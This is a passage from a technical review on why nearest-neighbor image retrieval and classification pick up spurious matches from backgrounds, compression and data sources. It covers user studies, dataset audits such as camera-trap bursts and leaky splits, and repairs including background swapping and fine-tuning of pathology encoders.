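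Knowledge also affects how people judge explanations other than neighbors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed most likely to accept a language model's wrong answer when it came with a short explanation.

### Neighbors from one class or from several

Neighbors from other classes might help to reveal errors that neighbors from the predicted class can hide. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 60 people and photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, 33 participants saw five training pictures from the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely. Each participant judged 30 predictions, drawn from a set in which half were wrong.

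| | Neighbors from one species | Neighbors from five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions that people rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All predictions that people judged correctly | 54.55% | 64.58% |

When people saw neighbors from only one species, they accepted more than three quarters of the wrong predictions. A novice who sees a tern beside five Caspian terns has little reason to doubt the label, because the display doesn't show how similar other tern species look. Seeing neighbors from five species made people more than twice as likely to reject a wrong prediction, but also more likely to reject a correct one.

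Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In this study, the classifier was right about 88.6% of the time on ordinary test pictures, not 50%. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates on those pictures, they would judge about 83% correctly with neighbors from one species and 76% with neighbors from five. Showing five species would lead to more correct judgments only if the classifier was wrong more than about 29% of the time. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, and in medicine a missed error can do much more harm than a false alarm. But the gain of ten percentage points would probably not carry over to a classifier that is usually right.

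Neighbors from several classes could also make spurious matches easier to find. A reader who sees five kingfishers on the same kind of riverbank can attribute the match to the bird, but if the neighbors are a kingfisher, a heron, a wagtail, a duck and a sandpiper, the riverbank is the obvious thing they have in common. The experiment did not test whether people notice the shared background.

In HIVE, people also had difficulty when they saw one prediction at a time. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's patches as the explanation, without class names, believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The 53.6% figure shows that participants were poor at detecting ProtoPNet's errors, but it is too close to half to show that they lean toward believing them.

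In another HIVE test, participants saw four predictions side by side, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With ProtoPNet, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The test used only pictures that the network had labeled correctly, so it can't show whether the comparison would help people reject a wrong label.

People may find a prediction less convincing when the display includes evidence against it. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson had 89 people rate predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The program explained each prediction by showing the most similar person in its records, described by sex, build, drinks, food and time in the pub. In one version, it also showed the most similar person with the opposite outcome. This lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about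 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

Gates and colleagues had expected the second person to raise ratings, because it should help readers see where the boundary lies, but ratings were lower. About half of the predictions were wrong, so the lower ratings may have been appropriate. The study did not measure whether the second person helped anyone detect a wrong prediction, so a designer who picks the display with the highest ratings could choose the one that makes errors hardest to notice.

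Some participants answered a series of questions that guided the program's search, while others entered all the information at once. The questions made no significant difference to the ratings, although Gates and colleagues had expected them to help by making the search more transparent. They take this as encouraging for systems with learned similarity, because people may find a decision well explained even if they can't see how the program measured similarity. For the same reason, a reader may not ask why a spurious match came up.

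### When neighbors help readers

Neighbors help people in some studies. In the 2021 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, 320 non-experts judged ordinary pictures and pictures with tiny misleading changes. On ImageNet, people who saw three neighbors were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the network's confidence. But on dog breeds, neighbors lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

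That drop does not apply to ordinary dog pictures. When the researchers left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbors reached 82.9% on dogs, better than any other group and slightly better than the network alone (81.1%). Neighbors therefore seem to help when the network makes its usual kinds of errors. On ImageNet, when the network was wrong with low confidence, the neighbors often looked clearly different from the query.

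*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether neighbors help people predict what a classifier will do. Each of the 149 participants saw 60 pictures, in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted whether the classifier would say so, and then learned the classifier's answer. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbors.

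By the third block, people shown neighbors correctly predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, compared with 12.8 for people who saw none. Those shown neighbors were evidently using them, since they did best when most of the neighbors belonged to the class the classifier was about to choose, and worse when few did. But the improvement was modest. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so someone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored 14.

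The neighbors may also have changed what people saw in the pictures. This group labeled 98.9% of the pictures correctly before the neighbors appeared, but only 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, when neighbors were shown. The other group stayed at about 98%. On one picture, 56% of the people with neighbors gave the right label, compared with 99% of those without. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people began to see the pictures as the classifier did. Some may instead have mixed up the two questions, which came one after the other. The effect is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pictures whose neighbors often belonged to the other class.

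One of the more successful participants had expected the classifier to rely on bats and gloves, but concluded that the field and the uniforms mattered more. This participant came close to identifying a misleading cue, though a baseball field is arguably good evidence that a picture is about baseball. Glasgow and colleagues don't say whether the participant saw neighbors. Still, the comment suggests that people without training can work out what a classifier responds to when they see many examples and learn how it classified them.

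Rajani and colleagues noticed shared colors and negations among the neighbors of misclassified sentences. Unlike an ordinary reader, they knew the true labels, chose to look at errors, were searching for a cue, and could test their suspicion by another method. A doctor who sees five similar scans beside a new patient's has none of these advantages unless someone builds them into the system.

Marking the parts that match may also help. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared plain neighbors with neighbors that had boxes around the five pairs of patches that contributed most to the similarity. About 700 people judged predictions for ImageNet objects or bird species, and they rejected wrong predictions more accurately with the marked patches than with any other display tested. The boxes may not explain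 the whole improvement, because the program also used the patches to re-rank the neighbors, so people saw partly different pictures.

This study probably comes closest to testing spurious matches that occur naturally, because the researchers searched the full training sets without filtering the neighbors. In one example, an ibex (a wild goat) stands against a blue sky with clouds. The plain neighbor vote labeled it "parachute" because the encoder had matched it with parachutes in similar skies. Anyone who sees the goat beside five parachutes will notice the error, and probably the similar skies. But if the query had been a parachute in the same sky, the same five neighbors would have looked like excellent evidence. The researchers also planted a cue, a patch that makes networks label images "toaster", but they used those pictures to test classifiers, not people.

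The 2022 study sorted its test pictures by whether the classifier was right, not by why the neighbors matched. No user study seems to have selected neighbors because they matched on a naturally occurring spurious feature, or asked people to tell such neighbors from good ones, so it is unknown how often readers accept them. To find out, researchers could change the background of each query and search again, as Kobs and Hotho did with the bicycle. They could then show people all the original neighbors, including those that dropped out of the new results, and ask which ones the encoder had matched on the object. Trials in which every neighbor has the right label would be the most informative, because readers could not use the labels to tell the neighbors apart.

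## Dataset conditions that make spurious matches common

The same encoder can retrieve good neighbors from one memory and spurious matches from another, depending on which stored examples share the query's spurious feature. The owner of a dataset can often see this risk before training, although readers can seldom tell from the neighbors alone what the encoder matched on.

### Five ways to compress the same memory

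Ramos and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression. They used six settings, combining three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two ways of storing color detail. They classified each ImageNet query by a vote of its ten nearest neighbors and each iNaturalist query by its single nearest neighbor. They kept the encoder and photographs the same and changed only which stored photographs had the query's compression, in five arrangements.

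| Arrangement | Stored pictures of the query's class | Stored pictures of other classes | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere (baseline) | Query's setting | Query's setting | |
| Different everywhere | Another setting | The same other setting | Usually slightly lower |
| Aligned with the label | Query's setting | Another setting | Higher with sensitive encoders |
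| Opposed to the label | Another setting | Query's setting | Much lower with sensitive encoders |
| Evenly mixed | Any of the six, at random | Any of the six, at random | Usually slightly lower |

In an example query from Ramos and colleagues, four of the ten nearest neighbors had the right label in the baseline, eight in the aligned arrangement and two in the opposed one. The encoder, an image-text model, was one of the most sensitive they tested, so the average effect can be much smaller. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gap between the aligned and opposed arrangements was 2.7 percentage points when the pictures were compressed and 4.2 points when they were resized instead.

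Compression had the largest effect overall, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the method of interpolation hardly mattered. Self-supervised models were the least affected.

A mismatch between the query and the memory does little harm by itself. If every stored picture has a different compression setting from the query, they all move away from it by a similar amount, and their order barely changes. Mixing the settings evenly within each class also does little harm. Each ImageNet class has about 1,280 stored pictures, and about 213 of them will have the query's setting, so plenty of pictures match the query on both class and compression, whereas none do in the opposed arrangement.

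The aligned and opposed arrangements are extreme because the researchers built a new memory for every query. But if a spurious feature correlates with the label in an ordinary memory, the conditions for a typical query are similar to the aligned arrangement, and those for one that breaks the correlation are similar to the opposed arrangement.

### How closely the feature tracks the label

Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories go together, such as labels and compression settings. It compares the number of examples in each combination, $O$, with the number $E$ that we would expect if the two were unrelated:

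$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(m-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the number of labels or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. $V$ is 0 if the label and setting are independent, and 1 in a two-class dataset where each class always appears in its own setting. $V$ is 0.87 for birds and backgrounds in the Waterbirds training images.

The earlier illustration of additive similarity, where the spurious feature counts 1.5 times as much as the label, shows how V affects a neighbor search. The table uses the same two classes of 1,000 examples and the same cutoff of 0.25, and varies only the share of examples that have their class's usual feature.

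| Share with the usual feature | V | Stored examples that match a counterexample query on both | Its expected neighbors: right label, wrong label | Right-label share, counterexample query | Right-label share, typical query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.4, 22.8 | 6% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 10 | 6.3, 22.5 | 22% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 50 | 26.3, 21.6 | 55% | 100% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 250 | 126.0, 17.1 | 88% | 99% |
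| 50% | 0.00 | 500 | 250.7, 11.4 | 96% | 96% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of wrong neighbors only halves, while the number of right ones rises from about one to about 250. So the counterexample query does badly mainly because the memory holds too few examples that match it on both features. The first exceptions added to the pattern help the most. Going from 99% to 95% adds 40 exceptions per class and raises the right-label share by 33 points, while going from 75% to 50% adds 250 and raises it by 8. In the bottom row, the spurious feature still affects similarity just as much, but it is no longer correlated with the label.

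The table assumes a fixed encoder. If the encoder was trained on data with the same correlation, the feature's weight will probably be larger too. To test this, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They applied that setting to a chosen percentage of the class's pictures and a random setting to the rest, then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset. The gap between the aligned and opposed arrangements in a neighbor vote grew with the strength of the correlation. The encoders' outputs also became better predictors of how a picture had been resized and which company made the camera, although the researchers had manipulated only compression.

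Weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, but strong ones did. When the test images had the same correlation as the training images, accuracy rose as the correlation grew stronger. A designer who tested only on data collected the same way as the training data would therefore have rated the worst encoders highest.

The same happens with captions and real camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted web pictures into 6,238 topics by caption and found, for example, that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained CLIP-style encoders on three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. The correlation between topic and camera settings (V) was 0.255 in the subset with the natural correlation, and 0.166 and 0.396 in the other two. The encoder trained on the subset with the strongest correlation was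 disrupted most by a change of camera and had the least accurate neighbor vote.

### Classes that come from their own source

Spurious features often correlate most strongly with labels when each class comes from a different website, hospital or camera, as in the merged COVID-19 X-rays. Pictures from the same source also share several of these features. Suppose a shared label adds 0.10 to the similarity of two pictures, while a shared background, camera and compression setting add 0.05 each. Each of the three adds less than the label, but together they add 0.15. An encoder could therefore pass a separate test for each feature and still retrieve neighbors by source.

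Stojnić and colleagues added a correlation to ImageNet in two ways. In the first, they gave some pictures in every class that class's setting. In the second, they gave every picture in some of the classes that class's setting. The second seemed to do more damage, but this may be simply because the same percentage produces a stronger correlation, as measured by V. If 20% of the pictures in every class follow the pattern, V is 0.20, but if 20% of the classes follow it completely, V is the square root of 0.20, or about 0.45.

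The square root also means that V can be low even when a few classes have a serious problem. Stojnić and colleagues measured a V of 0.047 between class and compression in ImageNet. Two classes in 1,000 with a compression setting entirely of their own would be enough to produce that value, even if compression were unrelated to class among the other 998.

Generated pictures may have the same problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained encoders on pictures of the ImageNet classes made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression. The gap between the aligned and opposed arrangements was still 2.0 points for compression and 6.1 for resizing. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the traces that went with each class in its own training data.

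Rare classes are especially likely to come from a single source. In *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a set of night pictures from animal-triggered cameras in Japan, sika deer and raccoon dogs make up about 70% of the animals, while many other species have tens of examples or fewer. If one camera took all of a species' pictures, that camera's background identifies the species as well as the animal does, and no stored example shows the species against a different background.

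### How many exceptions the memory needs

The number of exceptions matters as well as their share. In the illustration, when 95% of examples follow the pattern, a counterexample query has about 48 neighbors, and 55% of those neighbors have the right label. If the memory were ten times as large and the share stayed at 95%, it would hold 500 exceptions per class instead of 50. The 48 nearest examples would then be closer to the query, and about 92% of them would have the right label.

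Neighbor votes could still be accurate with an encoder that responds strongly to the medical center, if the memory held thousands of patches for every combination of diagnosis and center. If a small clinic used the same encoder with only 30 stored patches per combination, a vote among 50 neighbors could be much less accurate.

The calculation assumes that the new examples are independent. Ten photographs of one kingfisher in one garden count as ten exceptions, but they help only with queries that look like that kingfisher or that garden.

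### Classes that differ only slightly

When the classes look alike, a spurious feature needs less weight to decide the ranking. If the label's contribution in the illustration drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and everything else stays the same, with 95% of examples following the pattern, the share of a counterexample query's 48 nearest neighbors that have the right label falls from 55% to about 23%. For a typical query, the share stays at about 99%, so most tests would not show the change.

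Telling individual animals apart is an extreme case, because members of a species differ only in details such as spots or scales. Picek and colleagues tried to identify individual loggerhead sea turtles in 8,729 photographs of 438 animals. Removing the background helped, even though the photographs came from a moving camera underwater, where the background might be expected to reveal little about which turtle is in view.

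Similarity between classes makes an existing correlation between background and label more harmful, but it doesn't cause the problem on its own. Car models also differ only in details, yet in the background swaps by Kobs and Hotho, the encoder relied on the background less for cars than for birds or products. An encoder gains from using the background only when particular backgrounds go with particular labels.

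### Bursts of nearly identical pictures

Many image collections contain far fewer separate observations than images. According to *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), a camera trap takes three to more than ten frames each time something triggers it. The frames are seconds apart and show the same animal from the same viewpoint against nearly the same background.

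A burst in the memory gives one observation many votes. If one frame of a fox is among the query's nearest neighbors, the rest of the burst usually is too, so all ten neighbors may agree because the camera took ten pictures. If the match is spurious, every frame in the burst counts toward the wrong label.

Researchers disagree about where a burst ends. *SatoyamaCT* groups frames from one site if the gaps between them are no longer than 120 seconds, and keeps each group entirely in the training set or the test set. To count observations, it merges frames with gaps of up to 30 minutes. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026), a study of British camera traps, uses ten-minute blocks for some sites. Longer limits are safer if an animal tends to linger in front of the camera.

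### How random splits hide the failure

Bursts cause more spurious matches when the designer splits the data at random. Suppose 80% of the pictures go into the memory and the rest become test queries. A test frame from a burst of three then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of sharing its burst with at least one frame in the memory, and a test frame from a burst of ten is almost certain to. That other frame has the right label and the same background, light and camera, so even an encoder that captured nothing about the animal would match the two and get the label right.

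To measure the effect, *WildlifeReID-10k* (Adam, Čermák and colleagues, 2024) collects 140,488 pictures of 10,772 individual animals from 37 datasets and compares random splits with two stricter kinds. Nine datasets with usable dates get a time-aware split, which puts roughly the oldest 85% of each animal's observations in the memory and tests on the newer ones. The other 28 get a similarity-aware split, which links pictures of the same animal if the similarity of their DINOv2 embeddings exceeds a threshold. This split puts every linked group in the memory and divides only the remaining pictures at random.

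They then used the wildlife encoder MiewID to identify each test animal by the single nearest picture in the memory. The random splits had the same number of pictures per animal on each side as the stricter ones. The second score in the table combines how well the system identifies animals in the memory with how well it recognizes that others are new.

| | Random split | Stricter split |
|---|---|---|
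| Datasets with dates: known animals only | 81.5% | 69.2% (time-aware) |
| Datasets with dates: known and new animals | 72.6% | 55.9% (time-aware) |
| Datasets without dates: known animals only | 80.8% | 79.3% (similarity-aware) |
| Datasets without dates: known and new animals | 66.1% | 63.6% (similarity-aware) |

The time-aware split lowered accuracy on known animals by 12.3 points, but spurious matches may not account for the whole drop. Animals grow and pick up scars, which can also make newer pictures harder to match. MiewID's training data also included some of the same pictures, so even the lower figures may overstate its accuracy on animals that were not in that data.

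The similarity-aware split made much less difference, possibly because it catches only near-copies. If a leopard turns its head between two pictures, the pictures may fall below the similarity threshold and end up on opposite sides of the split, even though both show the same tree behind the leopard. The two kinds of split also cover different datasets, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

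Adam and colleagues checked the groups against known dates and found that choosing the threshold is a compromise. With a single threshold of 0.97, the program found 5,601 near-copies among 45,637 pictures but grouped 685 pictures with others from a different date. With thresholds set by eye for each dataset, it found 8,206 and made only 464 such mistakes. If the threshold is too low, the program also groups pictures that look alike because of the animal's markings, and removing those pictures from the test makes the task artificially hard.

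Near-copies of test pictures in the training set don't always raise accuracy much. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports that 94 (5.8%) of the 1,612 official test pictures in AQUA20, a set of underwater photographs in 20 categories, had a copy or near-copy among the training pictures. Sixteen of the 94 were pixel-identical to a training picture. Leaving out all 94 lowered one linear classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 91.1%.

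A simple limit explains why the drop was so small. If a share $d$ of the test pictures have near-copies, and accuracy on the other test pictures is $A$, then near-copies can raise overall accuracy by at most

$$d\,(1-A)$$

Near-copies in the training set can raise measured accuracy by at most the share of test pictures that have them, multiplied by the error rate on the rest. For AQUA20 this limit is 0.058 × 0.089, or about half a percentage point. If half the test pictures had near-copies and accuracy on the rest were 70%, it would be 15 points. The effect can also be larger in one class than the average suggests. In AQUA20's test set, 14 categories had no pictures with near-copies, while 17.1% of the turtle pictures had one. The limit covers only the near-copies that someone has found, not other pictures from the same dive.

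### An audit of British camera-trap pictures

Fergus shows how much work it takes to keep related pictures in the same dataset split. The training archive held 48,364 pictures, but file names identified the burst for only 38% of them. For the rest, a program compared embeddings and a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little when a picture changes slightly. Because dark night frames of unrelated scenes can have similar fingerprints, the program accepted a fingerprint match only if the embeddings were similar too. It found 27,357 groups, and Fergus assigned each group entirely to training, validation or testing.

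A later check found no near-copies across the split, but 16% to 18% of the validation and test pictures had the same camera framing as a training picture, with a different animal or at a different time. Keeping bursts together prevents the same moment from appearing on both sides of the split, but the same background can still appear on both. To prevent that, a designer has to hold out whole cameras or sites. Fergus cites an earlier study of Canadian parks in which a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the cameras it trained on to 68.7% at new ones.

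Even a separately collected test set can overlap with the training data. Fergus also tested on 21,640 pictures from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project, and found that 1,039 of them (4.8%) were exact copies of pictures in the archive. The copies came from 25 of the project's 51 contributors. Removing every burst that contained a copy left 20,212 pictures, but some of these could still come from cameras in the training data. A stricter test used only the 1,850 pictures from the 26 contributors with no copies, and none of these showed a red squirrel or a muntjac deer. The search compared files byte for byte, so it would have missed resized or re-saved copies.

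Fergus studied ordinary classifiers, which learn from many pictures at once. A nearest-neighbor vote is probably even more vulnerable to copied pictures, because it can take the label directly from one of them.

### What to count before training

Before training an encoder or building a memory, a dataset owner can make a table with a row for each label and a column for each source. This invented example counts tissue patches and the patients they came from.

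| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor | 400 patches, 40 patients | 380 patches, 2 patients | 0 patches |
| Normal | 420 patches, 42 patients | 410 patches, 38 patients | 600 patches, 55 patients |

The empty cell is the most urgent problem, because no stored example can match a tumor from Hospital C on both diagnosis and hospital. Hospital B's patch counts are balanced, but all its tumor patches come from two patients, and a third patient's tumor may not resemble either of theirs. V is 0.45 when calculated from patches and 0.55 when calculated from patients. The patient count is the better guide, just as events are a better guide than frames for camera traps.

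The owner can also compare the number of independent examples in each cell with k. If a cell has fewer than k, some votes on a query from that cell must come from examples that differ from the query in label, source or both.

When there are many categories, V needs to be compared with a baseline because chance alone makes it larger than zero. With 1,000 classes and 1.28 million pictures, V would be about 0.03 even if labels and compression settings were unrelated, so ImageNet's 0.047 is only modestly above chance. The owner can find the baseline for any dataset by shuffling the labels and recomputing V.

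With enough examples in every cell, the owner can go further and build training sets with different values of V. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) does this with slides from pairs of medical centers. One of its skin datasets, for example, has 133 benign slides from one center and 166 from the other. The study measures balanced accuracy at each level of correlation and uses the area under the resulting curve as a score:

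$$\mathrm{AUCC}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1})\,\frac{b_{t-1}+b_t}{2}$$

where $b_t$ is the balanced accuracy of a classifier that trained on data with correlation $V_t$. The score rewards accuracy and stability together, so it can't separate them. If V runs from 0 to 1, a classifier that falls steadily from 90% to 70% gets 0.80, and so does one that stays at 80% throughout. The curve itself is more useful to someone who knows the V of their own data.

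The owner can make the same table for traces that nobody could see in the pictures, as well as for hospitals or cameras. Image files often record the camera model and exposure, and the owner can work out a JPEG's compression settings from the file.

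## Attempts to remove spurious matches, and how far they worked

Collecting the missing examples can balance a memory, but a hospital that treats no tumors can't supply tumor examples. Researchers have therefore tried changing the training pictures, the encoder and the finished embeddings. A designer can also change which stored examples the search considers. Most of the tested repairs reduce spurious matches. Some also lower accuracy on ordinary queries, although part of that accuracy came from spurious matches.

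### New backgrounds for the training pictures

Kobs and Hotho tried to stop the encoder from learning the background. During training, their program cuts the main object out of each picture and pastes it onto one of 100 stock backgrounds, chosen at random. The background then no longer predicts the label, so responding to it doesn't lower the loss. The method needs no hand-drawn outlines and doesn't change the search.

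The table gives their retrieval scores with a contrastive loss, before and after this change in training. The test backgrounds came from a different set of 100.

| Test pictures | Original backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15.22% → 16.43% | 13.31% → 16.31% |
| Birds | 20.27% → 19.39% | 12.47% → 15.46% |
| eBay products | 37.98% → 31.52% | 4.17% → 24.09% |

On products, the score with original backgrounds fell by more than six points. Kobs and Hotho argue that the encoder needed the background to reach 37.98%. A seller's tablecloth can help match eBay photos of a lamp, but it doesn't help when a shopper photographs the same lamp at home, so the score with swapped backgrounds is probably a better guide to how well the encoder recognizes products.

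Some of the drop in score may instead have occurred because the new encoder trained only on pasted objects, which left it unfamiliar with ordinary photographs. The researchers also kept the training settings that earlier work had chosen for unaltered pictures. With ArcFace, another of the five loss functions they tested, the original score fell from 40.50% to 22.25%, and the swapped score reached only 16.53%. If the encoder had only stopped using the background, it should have scored higher on swapped pictures.

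The fix was also incomplete, since swapping the backgrounds still lowered the new encoder's score by about seven points on products and four on birds, though hardly at all on cars. Masks that cut off part of the object may explain some of the drop.

Upadhyay and colleagues tried a milder version of this repair, training MegaDescriptor with some of the pictures masked to show only the animal. A dataset was shortcut-driven if the encoder did poorly with the animal alone but kept much of its success without the animal's surface. The number of shortcut-driven datasets stayed at seven when 25% of the training pictures were masked, but fell to four at 50% and three at 75%.

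Matches also came to depend more clearly on the animal in a hyena dataset that the encoder had not trained on. But for cattle filmed by a drone, the encoder could still identify individuals when the animal's surface was removed, whatever the share of masked pictures.

### Altering color and fine detail

Masks don't remove capture artifacts, but altering images more strongly during training can reduce their influence. When Ramos and colleagues added color changes and blurring to CLIP-style training, compression and other processing had much less effect on a neighbor vote, although traces of the camera were harder to remove. The alterations helped both in training from scratch and in further training of an existing encoder. Such training may hurt results when color is part of the labeled concept, as with a bird's plumage.

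In pathology, a common approach is stain normalization, which adjusts the colors of every tissue image toward a standard before encoding. This can reduce differences in staining, but it doesn't necessarily remove differences in sharpness or noise between scanners.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple blur on systems that detect manufacturing defects by distance. These systems store pictures of flawless products and report a defect if a new picture is too far from its nearest neighbors. One system, D2Neighbors, compares pixels directly, and part of the distance came from fine grain unrelated to defects. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths pictures, the grain disappeared, the distances shrank, and the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

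They then blurred every picture in both the memory and the queries. The table shows the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect system. PatchCore compares embeddings of small patches instead of pixels.

| System | Original resizing | New resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
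| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Blurring improved the scores even for toothbrushes, where it might be expected to hide defects as small as a single bent bristle. The test covered only five kinds of product, which the researchers chose because D2Neighbors worked well on them.

### Removing CLIP's response to text

Researchers can also edit an encoder after training. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with a version of CLIP in which each layer produces a set of feature maps, each recording where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. They removed the maps in an early layer that responded most to text, so later layers never received that information. They then fitted new linear classifiers to the truck pictures.

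| Feature maps removed | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing one map recovered most of the loss, and removing five or ten recovered all of it. With 20 removed, the logo still made no difference, but the classifier had also lost features it needed to recognize trucks. A designer therefore has to choose the number carefully, preferably using a separate set of pictures with added logos, not used in the final test. These results come from linear classifiers, so they don't show how much the logo still affected which trucks were neighbors.

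Kauffmann and colleagues prefer repairing the encoder to repairing each classifier built on it, because every later task then benefits. But the repair also removes the feature for all of those tasks, including any that need it. For example, an encoder that no longer responds to text would be a poor choice for sorting pictures of shop signs.

### Further training for pathology encoders

The largest improvements in pathology come from fine-tuning (training an existing encoder further). Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their mean PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows six of them, with the index for Camelyon, where encoders had done worst, and the vote score averaged over 16 other tissue datasets.

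| Encoder | Camelyon index | Neighbor vote score |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.011 → 0.244 | 75.7 → 76.1 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 → 0.702 | 74.0 → 77.7 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 → 0.907 | 80.0 → 81.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 → 0.901 | 83.3 → 83.4 |
| H0-mini | 0.717 → 0.842 | 79.7 → 78.7 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 → 0.935 | 82.9 → 82.6 |

The fine-tuning data included nothing from Camelyon's five medical centers, so the encoders did not just learn to ignore those centers. After fine-tuning, clusters of Phikon-v2's embeddings also corresponded mostly to the presence of cancer instead of the medical center. Their adjusted Rand index rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for cancer and fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for the center.

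Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, which holds for their overall rankings. For neighbor votes alone, the score rose for seven encoders and fell slightly for three, with an average gain of about 0.6 points. Phikon remained a poor choice for tissue like Camelyon's, because about three quarters of its neighbors that matched on only the diagnosis or only the center still matched on the center.

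The researchers, who work at a company called Waiv, have released two of the fine-tuned encoders but have not published the training recipe. Others can therefore test those two encoders but can't repeat the training.

A second project had similar results. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the mean index rose for every encoder, by 0.048 to 0.366. But the share of neighbors with the right class fell for every encoder on patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The paper describes this drop as small compared with the gain in robustness. Some of the lost neighbors may have had the right label but been retrieved because they came from the same place, like the eBay matches.

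A designer can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained an adapter using strong image alterations. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting embeddings, but say only that the embeddings may be more robust on new data.

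### Correcting the embeddings

Correcting finished embeddings takes less compute than retraining the encoder. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* uses ComBat, a statistical method that shifts and rescales each number in the embedding so that its average and spread are similar across hospitals. The paper describes the method as promising for whole-slide embeddings but recommends more tests in other clinical settings.

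Filiot and colleagues found a reason to expect such corrections to work. They mapped one encoder's embeddings of tissue that a laboratory had scanned on seven machines. Each scanner's embeddings formed a similar shape but in a different place, as if the scanner had added its own fixed amount to every embedding. If so, subtracting that amount would undo the scanner's effect.

They nevertheless concluded that correcting the output would remove only part of the difference. Their evidence comes from searching for the same piece of tissue scanned on another machine. Fine-tuning raised the encoder's mean average precision from about 0.91 to 0.99 and improved matches in the middle layers as well as at the output. This shows that fine-tuning changed much of the network, but the researchers don't report a comparison with plain subtraction, so we can't tell how well subtraction would have done.

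Projection removes a whole direction from the embedding, using the formula given earlier. It worked very well for removing language from the embeddings of the Swiss court summaries, but it is riskier when the spurious feature correlates with the label.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. There are equally many birds of each kind, and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. Subtracting the average embedding of the land pictures from that of the water pictures should give the background direction, (0, 2). But most water pictures show waterbirds and most land pictures show landbirds, so the result is (1.8, 2), which reflects the kind of bird almost as much as the background.

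Removing a direction from a two-number embedding leaves one number per picture:

| Picture | Embedding | After removing (1.8, 2) | After removing (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 0.07 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | −1.41 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −0.07 | −1 |

Removing the wrong direction makes waterbirds on water almost identical to landbirds on land. These two groups make up 95% of the pictures, so a memory that worked for typical queries before the repair works for hardly any of them afterward.

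The designer can get the right direction by comparing backgrounds within one kind of bird, for example waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land. This requires counterexamples, and the Waterbirds dataset has only 56 waterbirds on land, so their average is a rough estimate in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. ComBat can cause the same problem if one hospital supplied mostly tumors, since making the hospitals' averages equal also removes part of the difference between tumor and normal tissue. Comparing hospitals within one diagnosis helps here too.

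Better estimates can't remove every overlap, because hospitals also differ in their patients, as de Jong and colleagues pointed out.

### Leaving out neighbors from the query's own source

The search can skip stored examples from the query's own hospital, camera or burst. This leaves the encoder and embeddings unchanged, but it requires a recorded source for the query and every stored example, as well as enough examples of each class from other sources.

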